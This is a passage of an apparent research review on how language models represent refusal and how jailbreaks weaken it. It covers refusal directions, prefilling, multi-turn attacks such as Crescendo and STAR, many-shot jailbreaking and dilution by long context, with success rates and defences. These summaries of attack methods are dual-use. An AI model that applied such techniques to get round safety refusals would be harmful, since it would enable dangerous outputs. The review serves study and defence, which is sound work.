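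The reason for a refusal also seems to have its own representation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) extracts one direction from refusals on safety grounds and another from refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding either direction increases refusals, and which one is added affects the explanation the model gives. The effect is strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

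### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Because the model refuses the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, the difference of averages cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues noted that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal by including harmful instructions it mistakenly accepted and harmless ones it mistakenly refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for the accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they resembled those for other accepted instructions. The first position seems to carry information about harm,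 and the second about whether the model will refuse.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone do not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harmless instructions to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

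In a comment on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader observed that answering "No" to the test's question is different from declining to answer, so steering towards refusal had apparently failed to produce a refusal. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words such as "No" more likely. If so, the test shows that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm, but it reveals less about the refusal direction, which would have favoured "No" in any case.

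Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged. Some of that signal may form before safety training. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* is an exploratory study of one open model at different stages of training. It found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly, while directions from after pretraining worked much better.

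A jailbreak could then work by hiding the harm from the model or by stopping the model from refusing once it has recognised the harm. Zhao and colleagues found some jailbreaks that lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that the most effective jailbreaks substantially lowered the harmfulness signal, though not all types did.

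Both findings can be right if attacks differ, and *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. It measures both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak, and reports similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | High |
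| Automated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

This is some of the best evidence that attacks on refusals differ in mechanism as well as in form. A defence that monitors only one of the signals before the reply begins would miss at least one of these attacks. The middle row also counts against the idea that the refusal direction alone determines whether the model refuses, since the signal was present and the model answered anyway. Chua and colleagues plotted only successful attempts, so their results do not establish that the patterns in the table distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

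### Recognition of harm during a reply

The last column of that table raises the question of why a model with shallow alignment does not stop if its activations still carry a signal of harm while it writes a harmful answer.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, studied this with much longer prefills than Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of those answers to prefill other models' replies. With only 25 tokens prefilled, the open models' refusal rate on one standard set of requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted better at first, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens. Recovery training helped Gemma-2-9B, but with 500 tokens prefilled, the retrained model refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on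 the test set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training moves the failure further into the reply without removing it.

Many of the models promptly refused when the harmful answer was interrupted with the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate went back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The weights had not changed, so the models must have had the ability to refuse all along.

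Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate at the inserted tokens across a range of model families. Activations at these tokens became easier to classify as the reply went on, while those at the last ordinary token of the answer became harder to classify.

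Part of that growth is unsurprising, because several hundred words of explicit instructions are easier to identify as harmful than an ambiguous request. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The refusals after an interruption are stronger evidence that the model uses it, because the model produces them itself. But one DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after the interruption, even though the probe still classified its activations almost perfectly.

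These results fit the earlier ones. Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from the formatting tokens just before the reply, and Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse much less often when those tokens are missing. Training seems to have tied refusal to the start of the assistant's turn. The model still has information about harm later on, but in ordinary writing it doesn't reliably turn that information into a refusal.

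### Where reasoning models refuse

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the choice to refuse or comply can arise at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

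In every model, the scores for a request varied less within one chain of reasoning than across all five. They would have varied equally if the model had decided before it began to reason. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that learned to reason about safety policy through deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. However, its scores also varied little across chains, because it refused most requests.

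To find where in a chain the decision occurs, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests per model for which the choice of chain mattered most. They kept the first sentence of a chain and regenerated the rest ten times, then kept the first two sentences, and so on. The outcome became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model trained to imitate the same larger model.

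A chain of thought does not guarantee deliberation. The distilled model still seems to make a shallow decision, but in the first words of its reasoning rather than of its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide, but their two example models also differ in size and safety training. They also picked these requests because the reasoning determined the outcome, so the pattern may not hold for requests that a model nearly always refuses.

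Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, located the failure at the end of the reasoning instead. They trained a probe to predict refusal and measured its score throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, including the same distilled Llama, the score rose, stayed high, and then dropped abruptly over the final tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%.

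The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may have been detecting harmful subject matter as much as an upcoming refusal. A high score during the reasoning could then mean that the model had detected the harm but was already going to answer. The attention-head experiment does not depend on the interpretation of the probe, and it indicates that the last few tokens also matter.

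The refusal direction carries over only partly to reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed it from four of them, all four complied more often, but less reliably than ordinary chat models. Performance on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%, so the direction was not cleanly separate from other abilities in these models.

### From altered activations to prompts

Removing a direction changes the activations at every layer and token, whereas a user can only choose the text, and there may be no text that would have the same effect. These interventions therefore show what refusal depends on, but not what an attacker can do with a prompt. Even the claim that they show what refusal depends on needs some care, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, and explicitly not to establish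 that it causes refusal.

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string that gets Qwen 1.8B to comply when it follows a harmful request. Across 128 such requests, the suffix reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction normally attended to the request, but their attention shifted to the suffix when it was present. This offers an explanation of how the suffix works, but they tested only one suffix on one very small model.

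Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from one of their independent directions and searched for suffixes that would suppress it. The suffixes they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction outright. Text can therefore suppress at least one of the additional mechanisms, given a search that uses the model's weights.

These findings don't automatically extend to the other attack surfaces. Researchers need to measure separately whether a model's internal state drifts over a dialogue, whether long inputs dilute the refusal signal, and whether tools raise the threshold for refusing.

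How far the results extend to other models is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues warn that theirs may not hold for larger or proprietary ones, and researchers could test the behaviour but not the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the only such model in these experiments. The training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open base models to refuse using each of three methods: imitation, imitation with written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. The refusal directions differed by method in all three models, and training with reasoning changed them most. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, whereas the other methods produced a peak.

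No method was best on every measure. For Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial prompts was 44% after imitation, 39% after imitation with reasoning and 3% after ORPO. But the ORPO model also refused 32% of harmless test requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1% for the model trained by imitation with reasoning. Part of the difference may be due to the training data, because ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers and Nguyen and colleagues had to train it on a different selection of data.

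## Experiments on conversation: how earlier turns weaken refusal

At each turn of a conversation, a language model's input includes its own earlier replies. The user therefore shapes that input both through what they write and through what they get the model to write.

Earlier turns could weaken refusal in two ways. A user can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look innocent, so the conversation may never contain a request like the ones the model learned to refuse. Several helpful replies on a sensitive subject may also make another one more likely, as expected from the mixture argument.

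In a conversation, the model writes the opening of each reply itself, which a prefilling attack would write for it. The model can refuse at every turn, so earlier turns help an attacker only if they make a later refusal less likely.

### Crescendo and the first human tests

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described an attack called Crescendo. The user opens with a general question related to the goal and then builds on the model's replies, rarely or never stating the goal outright. They compared this to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

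Manual attacks succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of seven models and ten tasks, though a filter on the Gemini service caught two of the successful outputs. The tasks varied a lot in severity. One was a recipe for an illegal drug, and another a profanity-filled rant about inflation.

Russinovich and colleagues allowed themselves up to four attempts at each task. In most attempts, they edited and resubmitted any message the model rejected, which also removed the refusal from the conversation. So the result combines the effect of conversation with the effects of retrying and of hiding refusals from the model.

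Later in 2024, in Li, Han and colleagues' *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, experienced human testers attacked four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat interface. The paper compared the testers with six automated single-turn attacks on 240 HarmBench requests.

| Defence | Human testers, several turns | At least one of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
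|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Against latent adversarial training and CYGNET, the testers' success rate exceeded 70%, while the best automated attack's stayed in single digits. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers and are not directly comparable. DERTA, which trains a model to refuse at later points in a reply as well as at the start, did worst of the four defenses. The testers' successful conversations became a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ).

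Up to three testers worked on each request, each for up to 30 minutes and with no limit on the number of messages. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but the study had no comparison group limited to a single turn. The gap in the table could therefore come from human skill, persistence or the use of several turns, and the MHJ team urges caution about comparing the two kinds of attack.

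### More turns are also more attempts

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) generalized this doubt, arguing that much of the apparent gain from conversation may come from extra attempts. A five-turn attack gives the model five chances to comply, whatever the earlier turns contain.

*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack, succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% in a single turn. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and to learning from the model's replies, but these effects can be hard to separate from the effect of trying more often. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries at one request are not independent, since some requests are much harder than others, so repetition alone would probably achieve somewhat less. Even so, the two figures are only weak evidence that conversation matters.

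Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much published multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They ran five of them on 159 HarmBench requests, first with the original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Since the attacks had come with different judges, they also counted only the successes on which three judges agreed. These are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5:

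| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost between 43% and 57% of their successes under the smaller budget. Foot-In-The-Door kept most of its successes under the smaller budget but lost nearly all of them under stricter judging. Crescendo, which had looked weakest, finished second. Much of the progress that earlier papers reported in conversational attacks therefore came from larger searches or more lenient judging.

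But all five of these attacks use conversation, so the comparison cannot show whether conversation works better than a single prompt given equal effort. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) is better suited to that question because it gives each multi-turn attack one attempt per request and at most five turns, and gives the single-turn attacks roughly as many calls to the target. For example, PAIR, a single-turn attack in which a second model uses each reply to rewrite the prompt, can query the target five times, but the target never sees the earlier prompts. If the multi-turn attacks still succeed more often under these limits, the number of calls is unlikely to be the reason.

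*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) kept the content of prompts constant and found that the outcome could depend on whether that content arrived all at once or over several turns. Better protection against one format did not guarantee better protection against the other, so splitting up a request does not always help the attacker.

### Changing only the history

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests the role of conversation history most directly. Its program, STAR, opens the conversation with a professional role and a milder wording of the request. A second model then writes further messages for up to seven turns, guided by a judge's scores. If the target model refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the record with a harmless substitute, so the target does not see it on the next turn.

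The targets were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 3 models. All were old by the time the paper appeared, so its success rates are a poor guide to current systems. STAR obtained full compliance at some point in the conversation for 94% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests with Llama-3-8B, 96% with GPT-4o and 100% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested only on HarmBench, where it complied with 74% of requests.

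The experiments isolated the effect of history by changing only what came before the final message. Shuffling the earlier parts of the conversation substantially reduced compliance, although their content was unchanged. Cutting the earlier conversation short also reduced compliance, as did inserting a refusal, especially near the end or in place of the opening. Because the target model received the same final message each time, extra attempts cannot explain these differences.

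The mixture argument predicts the protective effect of a past refusal, and this effect helps to explain why both Crescendo and STAR keep refusals out of the conversation. The argument fits less well with another result, that keeping only the last two parts of the history produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. If evidence simply accumulated, the opposite should happen. The STAR paper suggests that the middle of a conversation becomes noise once its opening is removed.

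The result may also reflect a selection effect, because the test seems to have started from conversations where the attack had already succeeded, and almost any change to a successful attack will tend to make it less successful. A stronger test would also add compliant turns to conversations where the attack had failed and check whether it then succeeds.

STAR's ablations removed one component at a time, using Llama-3-8B and the JailbreakBench requests. They give a rough idea of how much the conversation history contributes.

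| Component removed | Fall in success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | 25.5 |
| Retries | 19.7 |
| Professional role | 17.8 |
| Rules for keeping up progress | 14.7 |
| Milder wording | 11.6 |

Removing the conversation history lowered the success rate the most, by 25.5 points from 94%. Separate prompts with no history still succeeded nearly 70% of the time, so on this small model rewording and repetition were enough for most of the requests, and conversation history made the attack work on a substantial minority more. The effect of retries is harder to interpret, because removing them also left refusals in the history.

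### What changes inside the model

The STAR team also measured Llama-3-8B's activations along the refusal direction. At the last layer, the value was 2.35 for a direct harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. The value falls at every turn, which the team describes as a steady drift away from refusal, but 94% of the total fall happens at the first turn, when the model had not yet complied with anything. The role and the milder wording must therefore cause most of the fall, while the later turns mainly keep the value low.

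An attack also seems able to succeed without a low value along the refusal direction. Values were clearly positive after X-Teaming's strongest conversations, yet X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of the JailbreakBench requests to the same model. A low value isn't a reliable sign of an attack either, because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also have low values.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked at harmfulness rather than refusal. They studied Crescendo on Llama-3-8B and on a version of it with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's activations. Its developers fine-tuned the model on harmful examples to minimise

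max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)),

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the fine-tuning, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The expression reaches zero when the two are perpendicular. Harmful text then produces activations unlike those the model would normally use to continue it, and the output may break down into nonsense. A second term keeps the activations on harmless examples close to what they were.

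In its developers' tests, the defence had held unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated Crescendo 20 times on each of ten harmful goals, and it succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model and 64.2% against the ordinary one. The program could take up to ten turns and back up ten times after refusals, so some of the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% may again reflect extra attempts. The small difference between the two models can be read more directly, since both faced the same attack.

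To find out why the circuit breakers failed, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges. The probe was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took five conversations in which the attack had succeeded and applied the probe to the final, harmful answer in each, varying how many of the preceding turns the model could see.

When the context included only the last turn, the probe usually classified far more of the answer's tokens as harmful than when it included two or more turns. With the full conversation, the model's activations were closer to those for harmless text. The answer was identical in every condition, so the earlier turns must have changed how the model represented it. Circuit breakers respond to activations that resemble those for harmful single-turn text, but the activations at the end of a Crescendo conversation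 bore little resemblance to them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two tests on the model's own replies. When they pasted the whole conversation into one user message, the probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. When they prevented the model from attending to its earlier replies, the answer looked more harmful in some cases but barely changed in others.

These results count against a literal reading of the foot-in-the-door analogy. People may agree to a larger request because they have already agreed to a smaller one, but these models responded in much the same way whether the earlier text was labeled as the assistant's or the user's. Their responses depended on what that text said, and in some conversations the user's messages seem to have produced most of the effect. A real attacker still needs the earlier turns, because otherwise they would have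 to write the model's replies themselves.

This evidence comes from five hand-made conversations with two versions of one small model, and the attack succeeded in all five. The probe was also trained only on single-turn exchanges, so it could be reacting to some other feature of long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that whichever explanation is right, a defence trained on single-turn data fails to carry over to multi-turn conversations.

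### Which parts of an attack matter, and whether more turns help

Zhang and colleagues built *MT-JailBench* to swap parts between attacks. When they replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of the other attacks, success fell substantially. Changing how an attack revises a failed message or decides when to retry made a more moderate difference.

In Crescendo and X-Teaming, the attacker writes each message after reading the target's last reply, whereas in the other three attacks the messages are planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why those two did best. If so, a conversation helps the attacker partly by providing information, in addition to any effect it has on the model.

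They also compared two ways of varying the attacks. X-Teaming listed different strategies and tried them one by one, while Crescendo kept a single strategy and relied on randomness to produce different conversations. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates, which suggests that repeating a good attack can work as well as inventing new ones.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the number of turns in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, all written in advance. They found that these conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts with the same harmful aims, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. However, this comparison favours the conversations. Song and colleagues had kept only those that worked on several open models, and a different program wrote the single-turn prompts.

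In a smaller test that avoids the selection, Song and colleagues had their attack models, without further training, turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations of different lengths.

| Target | Original request alone | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations worked better than the bare request on all three models, but going beyond six turns raised success only slightly on two and lowered it on the third. The attack models had trained mostly on two to six turns, and their longer conversations strayed slightly more from the original request, so a better attacker might gain more from the extra turns. The bare request is also a weak baseline, since any competent rewording might beat it.

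Repeated attempts had a much clearer effect. On the main benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the scripted conversations succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 63.0% of the time on the first try, 88.5% within five tries and 95.7% within ten. The choice of judge could change the measured success rate even more. For the DeepSeek model, the first-try rate was 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 83.3% with Llama Guard, a classifier that often labelled that model's harmless answers as harmful.

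### Newer proprietary models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, is a broader comparison of newer ones. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. The study tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of the single-turn prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

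| Model | Single-turn prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's three Nova models reversed the trend, with multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points below their single-turn rates. This should not happen if conversation always weakens refusal, or if a multi-turn attack is simply a single-turn attack with more chances. But the single-turn and multi-turn rates come from different sets of prompts, and Cisco deliberately included single-turn prompts with high success rates. The Nova models may just have been unusually vulnerable to those prompts.

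Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal". It does not control for the content of the attacks or the number of chances to succeed, so it is better suited to comparing models under the same attacks. In the clearest example, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn rate by 45 points and the single-turn rate by only 10.

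## Experiments on long contexts: how length and examples weaken refusal

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

A longer context could weaken refusal in three ways. The model may pick up a pattern of harmful answers from examples in the context. It may refuse less reliably simply because the input is long. Or it may lose an earlier instruction, especially if software shortens the context. These effects are hard to separate in experiments, because adding examples also adds length and moves earlier instructions further away.

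### Learning from harmful examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled the context with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answered up to 256 harmful questions, then put the attacker's real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful behaviour.

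As well as counting successes, they measured the probability that a model gave to a harmful answer, which can reveal a change even when such answers are still rare. With n examples in the context, it followed a power law:

−E[ln P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

E is the average over requests, and a lower value means that harmful answers are more likely. C reflects how unlikely harmful answers are with few examples, α is how quickly E falls as examples are added, and K is the floor for E.

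Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. One example gives 8 nats, or a probability of about 0.03%. Sixteen examples give 2 nats, or 14%, and 256 give 0.5 nats, or 61%. An attacker would need 1,024 examples to reach 61% if safety training doubled C, and 65,536 if it halved α instead.

Ordinary safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged, as did training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. After either kind of training, the attack needed more examples but still worked. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B.

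Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, including harmful ones. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, developers can't easily remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

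Under the mixture argument, examples similarly accumulate as evidence for a harmful component. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) adds that redundant examples should contribute less. That would fit another finding by Anil and colleagues that examples from a single unrelated topic failed while examples from many topics worked.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same kind of power law in Llama-3.1-8B, but training had a different effect. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, and the curve became much flatter. With 48 examples in the prompt, the most that reliably fit in the context they used, the original model was highly vulnerable and the fine-tuned one almost never failed. The fine-tuned model also refused harmless requests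 less often than the original.

The length of the training attacks may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as those in their tests, so they did not measure whether the protection extends to longer ones. On one of their four datasets, harmful answers still became more likely as examples were added, and they projected that jailbreaks would begin to work again at about 256 examples.

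### What one refusal can undo

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations for a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They compare this to temporary fine-tuning because, under a first-order approximation, reading the examples shifts the activations much as a small training step on them would.

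They then added one fixed example of a harmful request being refused. Its position greatly affected the share of HarmBench requests on which a 32-example attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Position of the refusal example | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

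Over-refusal rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one standard test, so the model was not just repeating the refusal whatever the user asked.

The theory behind the defence does not fully explain how well it works. If examples simply added up, their order would not matter. In models like these, later tokens cannot change the activations of earlier ones, so an example placed after the request cannot reverse the shift in the request's own activations. It must affect the reply in some other way, perhaps because the most recent example of how to respond is a refusal. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on Claude 2.0. Refusal examples placed before a 205-example attack cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after it cut the rate to 2%.

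### Harmless examples

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the examples need to be harmful. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a single pair repeated, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text, then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions. Harmless pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, meaningless text also worked at least as well as harmful pairs. Success depended more on the total length than on the number of examples.

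This counts against the idea that models learn harmful behaviour from the context, since most of these contexts contained none. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models pick up a general tendency to answer. That could explain the effect of the harmless questions and answers, but not the effect of the essays or the meaningless prose, which contain no exchanges of that kind.

However, all of these comparisons began with an instruction meant to weaken the model's safety behaviour. In an earlier test with harmful examples and an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The filler may therefore make a jailbreak instruction more effective without being enough to jailbreak a model on its own. Some of the weak points also appeared in short contexts of only 512 to 1,024 tokens.

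Without instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as Anil and colleagues would predict. Instruction tuning made it more resistant to the harmful examples but less resistant to the harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to refuse after a long list of harmful answers. If so, in-context learning could still explain the original attack, and the newer result would show that a targeted fix can hide its effect.

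Kim and colleagues also found that as the number of examples grew, harmful answers became steadily more probable in Llama-3.1-8B, yet the attack's success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. The probability of a harmful answer can therefore follow a power law even where the attack rarely works. *PANDAS* (2025) likewise reports that more examples did not consistently raise success rates on open models of around 8 billion parameters. It suggests that small models may retain long inputs poorly, or that developers may have trained against attacks with particular numbers of examples.

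Evidence on frontier models is thin. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested plain question-and-answer examples on GPT-5.4 as a control. With three harmful and three harmless examples, none of 50 attempts produced a harmful answer. But five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 either, so this result is weak evidence of what hundreds would do. Chen and colleagues used 256 examples on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with success rates of only 10.7% and 12.1%. The plain version of the attack seems to have become much weaker against large models, though it still sometimes works.

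### Length without examples

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools.

With the maximum amount of random padding after the task description, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as the prompt approached the limit of the model's context window.

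No single effect of length on safety training would produce all of these patterns. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something else triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model that has lost track of its task among thousands of random tokens might decline to continue, and a judge could count that as a refusal. They also accessed three of the four models through an intermediary service, which may have added its own filters.

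Padding lengthens the input and makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these two effects, though for classifiers used as external safeguards and not for the refusal layer. As harmless filler extended the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When repetitions of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the share fell by only about 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

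Dilution may also affect refusal in reasoning models. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that a long stretch of harmless reasoning weakens the signal that leads a model to refuse. They call this effect refusal dilution. They first gave 100 HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer.

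That test changed the prompt as well as the length, so they ran a more controlled one on Qwen3-14B. They kept the prompt the same and varied the amount of unrelated reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, activations along the refusal direction fell for harmful requests, especially in the later layers, but changed little for harmless ones. Over a shorter range, up to 4,000 tokens, the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt also fell relative to its attention to the harmless part. Both parts stayed the same length, so a change in the prompt cannot explain the drop.

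To test causation, Zhao and colleagues identified the 60 attention heads whose attention to the harmful part declined most consistently as length increased, then disabled six of them. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did, which is decent evidence that the selected heads help produce the signal. It is weaker evidence for the whole account, because they measured the strength of the signal rather than the share of requests refused, and did not test whether restoring the lost attention would restore refusal.

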